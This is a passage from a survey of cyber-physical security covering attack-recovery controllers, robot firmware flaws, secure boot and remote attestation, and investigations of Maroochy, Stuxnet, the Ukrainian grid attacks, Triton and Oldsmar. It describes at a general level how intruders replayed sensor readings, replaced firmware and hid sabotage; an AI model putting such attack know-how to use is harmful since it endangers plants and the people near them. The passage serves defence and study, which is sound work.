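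Zhang, Chen and colleagues use a separate recovery controller, in a variant of the Simplex architecture. In normal operation, a program stores recent readings and commands. When the alarm sounds, the system discards all readings since the attack began and starts from the last trustworthy state. It uses the model and the stored commands to calculate a range of states that must include the present one. It sets the deadline at the earliest time the process could become unsafe. It then looks for a series of commands that brings every state in the range into a set of target states by the deadline, without passing through an unsafe state.

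Suppose an attack on all the tank's gauges began ten minutes ago, when the level was 4.0 metres. The pump has run at full speed since then, and the town has drawn between 0.3 and 0.5 cubic metres a minute, so the level is now between 4.25 and 4.35 metres. If the pump keeps running, the water could reach the rim in 18 minutes. If the controller stops the pump, the level will be between 4.0 and 4.2 metres after ten minutes, whatever the gauges read. The range of possible levels will have widened from 10 centimetres to 20 by then and will keep widening, so somebody has to find a gauge that works.

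The researchers simulated five systems under three types of sensor attack: adding a false amount to the readings, delaying them, and replaying old ones. Their method brought all five systems back to the target under all three attacks.

| Simulated system | Time from attack to alarm | Time for recovery | Time to calculate the commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning vehicle | 1.6 s | 0.06–0.10 s | 0.7–0.9 ms |
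| Electrical circuit | 1.3 s | 0.16–0.36 s | 1.1–2.5 ms |
| Electric motor | 4.0 s | 1.1–2.0 s | 1.8–3.8 ms |
| Aircraft pitch | 1.46 s | 0.34–0.42 s | 2.7–4.2 ms |
| Quadrotor drone | 1.1 s | 0.28–0.40 s | 6.1–11.0 ms |

The turning vehicle had the tightest deadline, three control steps (0.06 seconds) under the first type of attack, and an earlier recovery method missed it. The calculation always finished within one control step, though on the drone it took more than half of the 20-millisecond step. In a larger test with 45 state variables, it took 106 of the available 200 milliseconds.

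In every run, the system spent at least twice as long under undetected attack as it then needed to recover. Zhang, Chen and colleagues chose the alarm times, so the results do not show that a real detector would be as quick. They also assume that the detector correctly identifies when the attack began. This is easy when a reading suddenly jumps but hard when it drifts slowly, as the false position did on the yacht. If the detector puts the start too late, the calculation begins from a false reading and the guarantee no longer holds.

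The guarantee also needs a fixed limit on the model's error, and the method may find no suitable series of commands. Real disturbances such as gusts of wind have no firm upper limit, and a method that allows for very large ones may set a deadline that no controller can meet. *Fast Attack Recovery for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Burbano and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces the guarantee with a probability. At every step, its method searches for the commands most likely to bring the system quickly into the target set, then carries out only the first. For a car whose steering goes wrong because of a false sensor reading, the target might be the hard shoulder instead of the original lane. The researchers proved that the method always finds an answer when the target set is shaped like a strip, such as a range of water levels. They tested it on robotic vehicles, on drones and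 in simulators.

Both methods assume that the actuators carry out their commands. If the attacker controls the pump as well as the gauges, the recovery controller will command the pump to stop and calculate that the level is falling while it actually keeps rising. A second way to stop the inflow would help only if the controller used it without waiting for a sign that the first had failed.

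## Firmware audits of robots and tests of attestation

Whether a pump obeys a command to stop depends on its firmware. Security researchers have taken several commercial robots apart to see how easily an intruder could replace the robots' software. Others have built prototypes that let a small device prove which software it is running.

### An industrial arm

*An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues, 2017) reports an audit of a six-jointed ABB factory arm that cost about $75,000, including its cage and installation. The arm's controller contains several computers, including a main one that plans the movements and another that drives the motors. A hand-held touchscreen, the teach pendant, shows the arm's state and lets an operator steer it. A safety board, built mostly from relays and fixed circuits, stops the arm in dangerous conditions.

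Whenever the controller started, the motor computer and the pendant fetched their firmware from the main computer and ran it without checking where it came from. The researchers found flaws that would let an attacker on the same network take over the main computer and then replace the software on the other two. The motor computer also passes on the readings from the joint sensors. One break-in could therefore falsify every joint reading and every motor command, so it makes no sense to assume that an attacker can corrupt only one device in this arm.

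The researchers then tested what physical effects an intruder could cause. They altered a control parameter for one joint, and an arm programmed to move in a straight line strayed by up to 2 millimetres. An error that size can spoil some machined parts, and a slightly misplaced weld could weaken a car body. They also changed the pendant's firmware so that it showed the arm in manual mode with its motors off when the arm was in automatic mode with its motors on. An operator who believed the display might walk within the arm's reach.

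They prepared altered configuration files for the most destructive attack, which would have forced the joints past their limits, but did not run it. The technician who normally ran the arm looked at the files and agreed that they would wreck it. This expert opinion is weaker evidence than the measured 2 millimetres.

ABB confirmed all the flaws and fixed or mitigated them, although Quarta and colleagues note that some were hard to remove without breaking the controller's startup. A wired emergency stop would still halt the arm if someone noticed the problem in time. ABB's YuMi, a robot that works beside people without a cage, used the pendant's software to switch between manual and automatic mode. The researchers inferred this from its code because they had no YuMi to test.

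They also sent a survey to 50 robotics experts, and 20 replied. About 30% of those who replied had robots accessible from the internet, and 76% had never had a professional security assessment. Twenty replies are too few to describe the industry, as the researchers acknowledge.

### Unitree's walking robots

In September 2025 the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that the flaw affected two four-legged models and two humanoids, and let anyone within Bluetooth range take complete control. The robots didn't properly check the setup data they accepted, and they all used the same built-in encryption keys, so anyone who extracted the keys from one robot had them for all. A hijacked robot could also take over others in range.

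The researchers first contacted Unitree in May, and the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September it said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon.

One attacker could take over several of these robots, just as one firmware flaw could affect all the tank's gauges, so a group of the robots could not reliably outvote a hijacked member.

Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, examined the G1 humanoid more closely. In a ten-minute recording, the robot sent data on its battery, orientation and joints to remote servers every 300 seconds without notifying its owner. They still call its security the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot. When comparing it with the rest of the industry, they write that the G1 has no hard-coded secrets, which contradicts their finding about the shared keys. A longer report on the same robot, *The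 Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), gave it a B+, partly because one layer of its encryption withstood more than 500 attempts to break it.

That grade rewards secrecy, but encrypting a file does not necessarily stop anyone from replacing it. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes this problem. Unitree encrypted its firmware updates, but an attacker could obtain the key material, alter an update and have the robot trust it. The flaw appeared to affect every product Unitree was selling in February 2026. At that time, nobody had published a way to install such an update without the owner's knowledge.

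In August 2026 Olivier Laflamme published another way to take over a G1 from Bluetooth range. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Unitree fixed the cloud service part of the flaw within about two months and paid a bounty. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists firmware up to version 1.5.2 as affected in *CVE-2026-76640* (2026). *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) noted that nobody had verified which versions fixed the flaws. A version released on 1 September reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not checked it, according to *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026).

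Laflamme warns that an intruder could replace the G1's AI models, tamper with its perception and switch off collision detection on a machine that weighs about 40 kilograms. The demonstration, with two robots in one room, showed control of their computers but not a collision. New entries for Unitree's robots continue to appear in vulnerability databases. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) describes a critical flaw in the four-legged Go2, recorded in October, with no known exploitation.

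### How common the weaknesses are

Researchers study Unitree's robots partly because they are cheap and easy to buy, so the number of flaws found in them does not show that other makers build more secure robots. INCIBE has also published three flaws in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that Ghost Robotics sells to armed forces and security teams. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could steer it without logging in, and that an attacker could lock out its real operator. INCIBE listed no fix. NVD's entry for the lockout flaw, *CVE-2026-12991* (2026), dates from July.

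A public database of known flaws, launched on 2 December 2026, has 255 records specific to robots. Of these, 65.5% describe weaknesses that an attacker could exploit over a network without logging in or needing a user to do anything. Only 49.8% had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% of the records for AI software. The database's compilers judged that 31.8% could seriously affect physical safety, but this is an assessment of potential harm, not a count of demonstrated attacks. The share of all robots that are vulnerable can't be estimated from a database of known flaws.

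In *SoK: Cybersecurity Assessment of Humanoid Ecosystem*, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) tried to score the security of whole robots. They listed 39 attacks and 35 defences from 89 studies, then calculated how well the defences of three humanoids, Pepper, Digit and the G1, covered the attacks. The scores ranged from 39.9% to 79.5%. They tested the scoring with repeated random simulations, but these cannot show that a robot with a higher score is harder to break into. When they wrote, no major attack on a humanoid was publicly known.

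A four-legged robot poses dangers that a caged arm does not. Sabouri (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, calculates that a 50-kilogram robot moving at 3 metres a second carries 225 joules, about the energy of a 15-kilogram weight dropped from 1.5 metres. The robot must also correct its balance 100 to 1,000 times a second, and a delay of 50 milliseconds on a staircase can make it miss a step and fall. An intruder may therefore be able to cause harm just by slowing down the software.

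Most of the evidence in this survey comes from other machines, such as cars and drones. Only 15 of the roughly 130 sources are peer-reviewed studies that tested something on a four-legged robot. Sabouri also compares makers using public documents and notes that Boston Dynamics gives each Spot robot its own keys. This limits the damage from one stolen key, but it is not evidence that Spot lacks other flaws.

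### Signed updates and secure boot

A digital signature would stop an intruder from passing off altered firmware as the maker's. The maker computes a hash of the firmware, a short number that changes if any part of the file changes, and signs the hash with a secret private key. Each device needs only the matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot create them, so someone who extracts it from a robot still cannot sign an update.

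Old firmware also has a valid signature, so an attacker might reinstall a genuine version with a known flaw. To prevent this, the device can store the number of its newest version and refuse anything older. These protections don't work if nobody switches the check on, as happened at Polish substations attacked in 2025.

A signature checked only at installation doesn't protect against someone who later writes directly to the device's memory, so secure boot repeats the check at every start. Code that nobody can change verifies the signature on the next program and runs that program only if the signature is valid. Each program then checks the next one in the same way, up to the application.

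Secure boot on the ABB pendant would have rejected the firmware with the false display. It would not necessarily have prevented the 2-millimetre error, which came from an altered configuration file, not altered code. Quarta and colleagues therefore want makers to sign these files too. Factories also write their own robot programs, so the paper suggests that the maker certify a separate key for each customer. A factory could then approve programs only for its own arms. To keep programming convenient, the arm might require signatures only in automatic mode.

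Similarly, a robot with a learned policy would have to check the file that contains the trained network. If it checked only the program that loads the file, an intruder could replace the network without the check detecting it.

Secure boot also does nothing between restarts, which may be months apart on an industrial controller. Some of the flaws in the ABB controller let an attacker take over a program that was already running. Secure boot does not report its result to other machines either, so the tank's learned controller would get no indication of whether the PLC that supplies its readings had passed.

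### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation sends that information to another machine. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, described a general architecture for it in RFC 9334 (2023). An attester produces evidence about its own software, a verifier evaluates the evidence, and a relying party uses the result. On the tank, the PLC would be the attester, a server in the control room the verifier, and the learned controller the relying party.

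The server first sends the PLC a fresh random number, called a nonce. The PLC measures its memory, usually by computing a hash, and returns the measurement and the nonce with a signature over both. The server checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the measurement with a reference value for the approved software. Without the nonce, a compromised PLC could replay an answer it recorded before it was compromised. RFC 9334 allows timestamps instead of a nonce, but then the PLC needs a clock that the server can trust.

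Small devices often use a cheaper method than a public-key signature, a keyed checksum:

r = MAC(K, n, M).

K is a secret key that the device shares with the verifier, n is the nonce, and M is the content of the memory. Only someone who knows K can compute the right r for a new n. Each device needs its own K, because if all devices used the same key, as Unitree's robots do, anyone who extracted it from one could forge the answers of all the others.

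The compromised software must not be able to read K or compute r. Otherwise it could keep a clean copy of M and compute r from that. The device therefore needs a root of trust, a small part that everything else depends on and that the procedure cannot check. *SMART*, by El Defrawy, Francillon and colleagues (2012), showed how small this part can be. Its design puts the measuring program in read-only memory and adds a circuit that lets the processor read K only while running that program. The processor must enter the program at its first instruction and leave at its last, so other software cannot jump into the middle and steal the key.

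*VRASED* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2019) used a similar design and added computer-checked proofs of the circuit and the measuring program. The proofs cover this design on one type of microcontroller. They assume that the physical chip matches the design and that the attacker does not tamper with the hardware.

### Measuring the path a program took

A correct measurement of stored code does not prove that the device is running the code properly. An attacker who can corrupt a program's working memory may be able to make the processor execute legitimate instructions in the wrong order. Suppose the tank's PLC is programmed to check the level before it starts the pump. If an intruder makes the processor skip the check, the pump may keep running at 4.9 metres. The stored program has not changed, so its hash still matches the reference.

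*C-FLAT* (Abera, Asokan and colleagues, 2016) measures the path as well. The program consists of blocks of instructions, each with a number N, and the device updates a running hash every time it enters a new block:

Hᵢ = hash(Hᵢ₋₁, Nᵢ).

The final hash depends on every block and their order, so skipping the level check changes it. The verifier needs the set of legitimate final hashes, but a program with 20 independent yes-or-no decisions has more than a million possible paths, and each extra decision doubles the number. Loops add still more paths, so C-FLAT hashes each path through a loop once and reports how often the program repeated it.

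The prototype ran a syringe pump. The number of repetitions determines how much liquid the pump delivers, so an attacker who changed the dose would also change the report. In other programs, a false value can cause harm without changing the path. For example, the PLC on the tank could follow the right steps but with a stop level of 5.5 metres instead of 4.5. *OAT*, by Sun, Feng and colleagues (2020), addresses this by also checking that critical variables have not changed unexpectedly.

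The path is probably less informative for a learned policy, because a typical neural network performs much the same sequence of multiplications whatever the image shows. A safe movement and a dangerous one could therefore leave the same trace.

### What the prototypes cost

The costs below come from different chips and programs, so they indicate only the rough size of the burden.

| Prototype | What it measures | Hardware it needs | Reported cost |
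|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | Stored code | Small change to a microcontroller | About 10% more chip area |
| VRASED | Stored code | Small change to a microcontroller | About 0.45 seconds for 4 kilobytes at 8 megahertz |
| C-FLAT | Path taken | A protected mode found in many ARM processors | Extra time at every branch in the program |
| LO-FAT (2017) | Path taken | A dedicated circuit beside the processor | No slowdown, but more chip area |
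| OAT | Path taken and critical variables | A protected mode found in many ARM processors | 2.7% more running time |

Most of the chip area that SMART adds is read-only memory for the measuring program. VRASED added only a few per cent to the processor's logic, but it needed about 4.5 kilobytes of read-only memory and a little over 2 kilobytes of working memory. That matters on a chip that may have only 10 kilobytes of working memory.

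Measurement time is a bigger obstacle for motor controllers. VRASED does not let anything interrupt a measurement, because malware could use the pause to hide. On the tank, where the controller acts once a minute, a 0.45-second measurement is negligible. A walking robot would miss between 45 and 450 balance corrections in that time and probably fall over. Measurement time also grows with memory size. At the same speed, one megabyte would take nearly two minutes, although a faster chip or a built-in hashing circuit would shorten this considerably.

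Interruptible measurement would let the motor controller keep its deadlines, but malware could then copy itself into a part of memory that the device has already measured. *SMARM* (Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik, 2018) makes this harder by measuring the blocks of memory in a secret random order. If there are n blocks and the malware occupies one and moves at random after each measurement, it escapes a whole pass with probability

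(1 − 1/n)ⁿ,

which is about 37% for large n. After ten independent passes, the chance of escaping every time is about 1 in 22,000. The device therefore has to do ten times as much work to gain that confidence, although it can spread the work out.

Path measurement adds work at every branch, while the controller is trying to meet its deadline. A syringe pump is an easy test because its motor is slow compared with the processor. *ARI* (2023) found that recording everything could be too slow for autonomous vehicles with tight control loops. Its design therefore lets an engineer choose which parts of the program to measure in detail. This reduces the added work, but the verifier can detect less in the other parts.

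OAT's 2.7% suggests that a careful design can still have low overhead. But that is an average over the programs tested, and one slow cycle can make a motor controller miss a deadline. An engineer would need to know the longest delay that attestation could cause in the controller's own program.

### Changes between checks

A successful attestation shows the device's state only at the time of measurement. If the control room checks the tank's PLC once an hour, an intruder who arrives just after a check has an hour before the next one, which is long enough to make the tank overflow.

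More frequent checks do not entirely solve the problem. The verifier's request passes through the device's ordinary software, so malware can notice it, delete itself and let the measurement begin on clean memory. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes a remedy called RATA, in which a small circuit records when program memory last changed and the device includes this record in its answer. The verifier can then see that a change happened, even if the malware has restored the original code. The device no longer has to measure its whole program each time, so it answers in the same short time however large the program is. RATA records only changes to stored code, so detecting an attack that misuses existing code without changing it still requires path measurement.

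A compromised device can also withhold its report. The verifier should treat a missing report as a failure, although an attacker might then force a shutdown by cutting a cable. *ACFA* (Caulfield, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2023) lets the root of trust send its report even if the main software is compromised, and repair the device on the verifier's instructions. Someone still has to choose a safe fallback for a motor controller during the repair, as with the monitors that guard an AI controller.

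### Flaws in the trusted parts

All of these schemes fail if the root of trust has a flaw. In January 2023, Red Balloon Security reported that more than 100 models of Siemens' S7-1500, a widely used PLC, did not properly verify the first software they ran at startup. Someone with physical access could install altered firmware that the PLC would accept. The fault was in the hardware, so Siemens could not fix it with an update. Siemens released new hardware for some models and advised owners of the others to restrict access to them.

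AI systems are now finding such flaws. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes tests of language models on logic bugs, mistakes that make software break its own rules without crashing. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., the models found one in Caliptra, an open-source design for a root of trust in computer chips, and Caliptra's developers have since fixed the bug. VRASED's proofs protect better against such mistakes, but few commercial products have anything similar.

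In *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026), Anthropic reports a flaw in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware, and warns that the fix could take months to reach machines in use. This affects robots whose planner runs on a server, and even perfect attestation of a robot's motor controllers does not verify the server that sends them their targets.

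The reference values can also be wrong. If an intruder adds malware before the maker signs the software, the device will start normally and its measurement will match the reference, because the verifier checks only that the device runs the software the maker signed.

### Machines without a root of trust

Many working devices have neither secure boot nor protected keys. Industrial robots last a long time, and Quarta and colleagues note that owners hesitate to install updates that might halt production. A software update can add signature checks to some of these devices, but it usually can't add a key that the rest of the software is unable to read.

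*PAtt* (Ghaeini, Chan and colleagues, 2019) tested a way to attest an ordinary PLC through the machine it controls. The PLC ran a robot arm and slightly changed the order of its operations according to a measurement of its own memory. These changes did not affect the task but left a recognisable pattern in the sensor readings, and a PLC with altered memory produced the wrong pattern. The method detected the tested attacks with 97% accuracy, including some that reported false readings. It needs a task that can be varied harmlessly, which may not be possible with a single pump filling a tank, and an attacker who learned how it worked might be able to imitate the pattern.

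A simpler option is to place a new, attestable device between the old one and the network. This protects messages on the network, but the new device has to accept whatever the old one reports.

### Authentic readings and true ones

Signatures and attestation can establish that a reading is authentic, meaning that it came unaltered from the device named as its source, but not that it matches the physical world. A gauge that picks up a false echo therefore passes these checks. The GPS receiver on the yacht White Rose of Drachs would also have passed while it was receiving spoofed signals, because nobody had changed its software.

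*APEX* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2020) proves that a specific program ran and produced a specific output, in addition to proving what is in a device's memory. For example, it can prove that a fire sensor's temperature reading came from the approved measuring code and not from a program that invents temperatures, but it can't rule out that someone held ice against the sensor.

The protection attestation gives also depends on which devices it covers. Nagaraja and colleagues cite an attack by Liu and colleagues that altered camera images on the cable between the camera and the robot's computer. The attacker needs physical access but no privileges in the robot's software. If only the computer is attested, the attestation will correctly show that the approved program processed the images, even though they were altered. If the camera signed its images, the computer could detect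 tampering on the cable, but the camera would still sign an image of a misleading patch in front of the lens.

Attestation still makes the sparse-observability problem easier, because it can identify which devices are suspect. Suppose the tank has five level gauges with separate firmware, and two fail attestation. The controller can discard those two, and the remaining three can outvote one gauge that has picked up a false echo. Without attestation, five gauges can correct at most two false readings, so three bad gauges would be too many. Even with attestation, the guarantee fails if one attacker can send false echoes to two of the remaining gauges at once, and checking the gauges' software cannot rule that out.

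## Investigations of industrial sabotage, 2000 to 2021

Researchers took over the ABB arm and the Unitree robots to report their flaws. Intruders in working plants try to hide what they have done, so the published investigations of attacks between 2000 and 2021 had to reconstruct which devices the intruders controlled and what staff could see at the time.

### Maroochy Shire, 2000

Maroochy Shire, a district of Queensland in Australia, had 142 sewage pumping stations. A small computer at each one switched the pumps on and off, and used private radio to receive instructions and send alarms to a central computer. In late January 2000 the newly installed system began to malfunction. Pumps ran continuously or stopped without warning, stations lost contact, and some alarms sounded for no reason while others never arrived.

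The council suspected that the installation was at fault. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), the contractor, Hunter Watertech, reinstalled and checked the system while staff inspected pipes and valves, but nobody found a cause. The system kept no log, so engineers saw little more than messages such as "pump running" or "tank full". In early February, the contractor added a program that recorded all radio traffic.

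Abrams and Weiss's *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* uses the court record to explain how an investigator named Yager traced corrupt messages that seemed to come from station 14. He went there, found the station in good order and changed its identification number to 3, so any later message from "station 14" had to be false. On 16 March he managed to block the false station, but the intruder briefly shut him out of the network and came back as station 1. By then the council and its contractor had been treating the attack as a fault for nearly two months.

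The intruder was Vitek Boden, who had supervised the installation for Hunter Watertech until he resigned in December 1999. The council then refused him a job. He drove around the district with a stolen station computer, a laptop and a radio, and the network treated his messages as if they came from a genuine station.

The council sent crews to work the pumps by hand, but they could not keep up with so many stations. On 26 March about 800,000 litres of raw sewage overflowed and ran down more than 500 metres of open drain through a residential area into a tidal canal. This was only about half an hour's flow for the whole system. The alarms gave no independent protection because they used the same station computers and radio network as the commands. A float switch with its own telephone line could have warned staff which station was about to overflow.

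On the night of 23 April, someone disabled the alarms at four stations. Police stopped Boden's car shortly afterwards and found the equipment inside. The intrusions ended, but Idaho National Laboratory reports that the number of faults did not return to normal until October.

The evidence is unusually firm because a court tested it. Boden argued that malfunctions or council staff could have produced some of the messages, and pointed to identical ones from other station numbers. Experts replied that maintenance workers had sent the identical messages while trying to repair the damage. The laptop's startup and shutdown times also matched the logged attacks. The jury convicted Boden on 30 counts. Abrams and Weiss list the appeal as rejected, but the case history in Queensland Judgments (2002) shows that the Court of Appeal set aside six of the convictions and left the two-year sentence in place.

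### Stuxnet, found in 2010

Stuxnet is malware that altered the programs of Siemens PLCs, and its target was almost certainly Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. A Belarusian antivirus company found it in June 2010. *W32 Stuxnet Dossier*, a report from the security firm Symantec (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), counted about 100,000 infected computers by that September, roughly 60% of them in Iran. Most were not physically damaged, because the malware targeted one particular kind of industrial system. The report also suggested how Stuxnet had reached a plant with no internet connection, but called this scenario speculation.

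The plant enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in thousands of centrifuges, whose fragile rotors often broke even without sabotage. A protection system released excess gas pressure and closed valves around any centrifuge that began to fail. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) analyzed the malware's code and the plant's design and found two separate attacks.

The earlier attack took over the protection system. The malware recorded a short stretch of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while it closed valves and let the pressure rise. Operators saw normal readings, and alarms that relied on software did not go off. The plant's control program kept running on the false readings, but its commands no longer reached the valves. Small separate controllers still governed the valves that released excess pressure. Langner thinks, with some uncertainty, that the malware corrupted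 the calibration of these controllers' pressure sensors, so that every pressure registered as normal.

The later Stuxnet attack, from 2009, changed the speed of the rotors and did not replay anything. It suspended the control program, so any speed on display would have stayed at its last normal value. This would have looked right, because rotor speed hardly changes in normal operation. Langner notes that most accounts of Stuxnet mistakenly attribute the replay to this attack.

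The screens depended on the infected PLC. Watermarking would not have exposed the replay if that PLC had added the secret signal, because the malware could have read the signal. The malware would have had more difficulty falsifying readings from a speed or pressure sensor with its own display. Langner points out that workers could have heard the rotors slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection.

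The later attack left the protection system working, so it could still shut off broken centrifuges. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, add that Symantec had found no code that would stop the plant from emptying its centrifuges in an emergency. Safety equipment outside the malware's reach may therefore have limited the damage.

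Nobody has established how much damage the malware did. Albright and colleagues inferred from the reports of the IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, when it had at most 8,692 installed. Officials close to the IAEA said that up to 10% of centrifuges could fail in a year, which would be about 870. Losing 1,000 within a few months was therefore abnormal, but a batch of badly made parts might also explain it. Iran's president admitted that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges, yet the plant's output of enriched uranium rose over the same months. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, considered the evidence of damage circumstantial and inconclusive, and suggested that the episode may even have benefited Iran. Langner knew of no information on how many controllers the malware had infected.

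The code is much better evidence of what the attackers intended. The earlier attack monitored the centrifuges and stopped before it destroyed them in large numbers. Langner takes this as a sign that the attackers wanted to wear the rotors out without arousing suspicion. The plant was used to broken rotors, so extra breakages looked normal.

The Hacker News' *Pre-Stuxnet Fast16 Malware Tampered with Nuclear Weapons Simulations* (2026) reports on a sabotage program older than Stuxnet. The program corrupted the simulations engineers use to design nuclear weapons but left the machinery alone.

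### The Ukrainian power grid, 2015 and 2016

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, operators at a Ukrainian electricity company watched the cursors on their screens move by themselves and open circuit breakers at substations. Within half an hour, intruders had done much the same at two other regional companies, and about 225,000 customers had lost power. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the North American electricity industry's security centre, E-ISAC, and the training institute SANS, concludes that the intruders had been in the networks for at least six months. They had stolen staff passwords and used the companies' own remote access.

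The intruders also tried to hinder the repair work. They replaced the firmware in devices that passed commands from the control room to the substations, so that operators could not close the breakers remotely even after recovering their computers. E-ISAC compares this to blowing up bridges. They also wiped computers, scheduled backup power supplies to switch off and flooded one company's call centre with calls. Attackers damaged control devices in a similar way at Polish energy sites in 2025.

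Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), a companion to the one on Maroochy, reports that engineers drove to the substations and restored power by hand within six hours. More than two months later, the companies still could not operate the breakers remotely. Manual operation worked better here than at Maroochy, partly because a breaker stays closed once someone closes it, while a pump needs attention as the water rises and falls. The outage did little damage to the grid's equipment because an open breaker is a safe state for the equipment, though not for customers who need electricity in December.

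The account rests largely on interviews. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes a visit by an American team that spoke to staff at six organisations but could not examine the technical evidence. The sources differ on details such as the number of substations affected. Idaho National Laboratory counts more than 50, while E-ISAC gives at least 27 and considers that too low. E-ISAC's own report lists 30 at one company alone. There is less doubt about the cause. E-ISAC concluded that the intruders cut the power by operating the ordinary controls remotely. The malware found on the companies' computers, which early reports blamed, only helped them get in and delayed the recovery. In 2021 the US government attributed the attack to Russian state actors.

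CISA advises companies to plan for a control system that is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". In effect, the attack budget then includes every device the control room can reach. E-ISAC suggests reducing that budget by letting each operator's workstation control only part of the grid. An intruder at the workstation for the eastern breakers could not then affect the western ones.

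The second attack could run without a human operator. Shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016, a transmission substation near Kyiv shut down, and the city lost about a fifth of its power supply for a little over an hour. In June 2017, the security firm ESET published an analysis of malware it named Industroyer, which could send commands directly to breakers in the standard message formats that grid equipment uses. ESET thought it highly probable that Industroyer had caused the outage, because the code contained an activation time on that date. E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Malware Reportedly Used in the December 2016 Ukrainian Power System Attack* (2017) qualified the link with "reportedly" in its title.

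Industroyer also contained a component aimed at protective relays, the devices that open a breaker when the current becomes dangerous. The component failed because of a programming mistake. In 2019 Joe Slowik of the security firm Dragos argued that it was the real purpose of the attack. He thought the attackers expected staff to restore the power by hand, as they had the year before, and wanted the relays disabled when they did, so that the equipment would be damaged. Slowik inferred this motive from the code, and no such damage occurred. Manual operation has a weakness as a fallback even if he was wrong about the motive, because people who switch a system back on by hand rely on its automatic protection. They need to check that the protection still works before they start.

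### Triton, 2017

The protective relays in Kyiv were a safety layer, and in 2017 intruders attacked another, the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia that press reports later identified as Petro Rabigh. Each of its safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric, had three processors that ran the same program and voted on the result, so that the plant could keep running if one processor failed.

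The security firm FireEye investigated and reported in December 2017 that the intruders had gained remote access to a computer that engineers used to program the safety controllers. From there they used malware, which FireEye called Triton, to try to change the controllers' programs. On 4 August a check found that the program no longer matched across the redundant processors. The affected controllers treated this as a failure and shut the process down. FireEye judged, with moderate confidence, that the intruders had caused the shutdown by accident while still developing a way to do physical damage.

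This was the second shutdown, as one of the controllers had already stopped part of the plant in June. Julian Gutmanis, who helped respond to the incident, said in 2019 that the manufacturer had blamed the June shutdown on a mechanical failure. The plant restarted with the intruders still in its network. Similarly, Maroochy's engineers had reinstalled their software while Boden was still transmitting.

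The triple processors exposed the intruders, but they are designed to handle breakdowns. All three accept new programs through the same route, so an intruder who loaded the same false program correctly into each would cause no disagreement. The shutdown is good evidence for making a controller stop when its parts disagree, but weaker evidence that the next intruder would trigger the same check.

The controllers were separate from the ones that ran the process, but an intruder could reach them over the network. Each had a key switch that set whether it would accept a new program, and Schneider Electric said the switch had been left in the position that allowed changes. Turning the key would probably have blocked the attack. The only drawback would have been that an engineer had to walk to the cabinet for each legitimate change.

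An attack on a safety system can stay hidden for a long time because the system acts only when something goes wrong. If someone disabled the cut-off that stops the tank's pump at 4.8 metres, the level would look normal until the main controller overfilled the tank. Staff could discover the problem earlier by regularly testing the cut-off with the real pump and water.

The plant's owner has not published an investigation, so the public account comes mainly from security firms, the manufacturer and the US government. In March 2022 the US Justice Department unsealed charges against Evgeny Gladkikh, an employee of a Russian state research institute. The department alleged that the malware was meant to let the plant run unsafely while appearing normal, but that it caused two automatic emergency shutdowns instead. Unlike the case against Boden, these allegations had not been tested in court.

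### Oldsmar, 2021

On 8 February 2021 a Florida sheriff announced that an intruder had tried to poison the water supply of Oldsmar, a town of about 15,000 people. Three days earlier, an operator at the treatment plant had reported seeing the cursor move by itself and raise the set point for sodium hydroxide more than a hundredfold. Plants use small amounts of this chemical to make water less acidic, but large amounts cause burns. The operator changed the setting back at once, and news outlets around the world reported the incident as a narrowly averted mass poisoning.

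A case study by Idaho National Laboratory (2025) follows this account. It adds that the plant had alarms and redundant safeguards for dangerous chemical levels, and that officials thought the change would have taken 24 to 36 hours to affect the water supply. It also lists six techniques used in the attack and 23 signs that could have revealed it.

There may have been no attack. In 2023 Al Braithwaite, Oldsmar's city manager at the time of the episode, called it a "non-event" and said an employee had probably caused it by mistake. The FBI said its investigation could not confirm a targeted intrusion. That does not rule one out, because the plant's computers shared one password for remote access, according to a government advisory issued soon after the event, and this would have made it hard to show who had changed the setting. But an unconfirmed intrusion should not be counted among the attacks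 on water supplies, and the 23 signs may describe an attack that never happened.

The plants at Maroochy and Oldsmar both lacked records that could have quickly shown whether they had been attacked. Maroochy's engineers mistook sabotage for a fault, and officials in Oldsmar may have blamed an intruder for an employee's error. The Oldsmar incident also provides little evidence of how good the plant's safeguards were, because the operator corrected the setting before any alarm had to work. The 24 to 36 hours that the water would have taken to reach customers is the officials' estimate.

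### What changes with a learned controller

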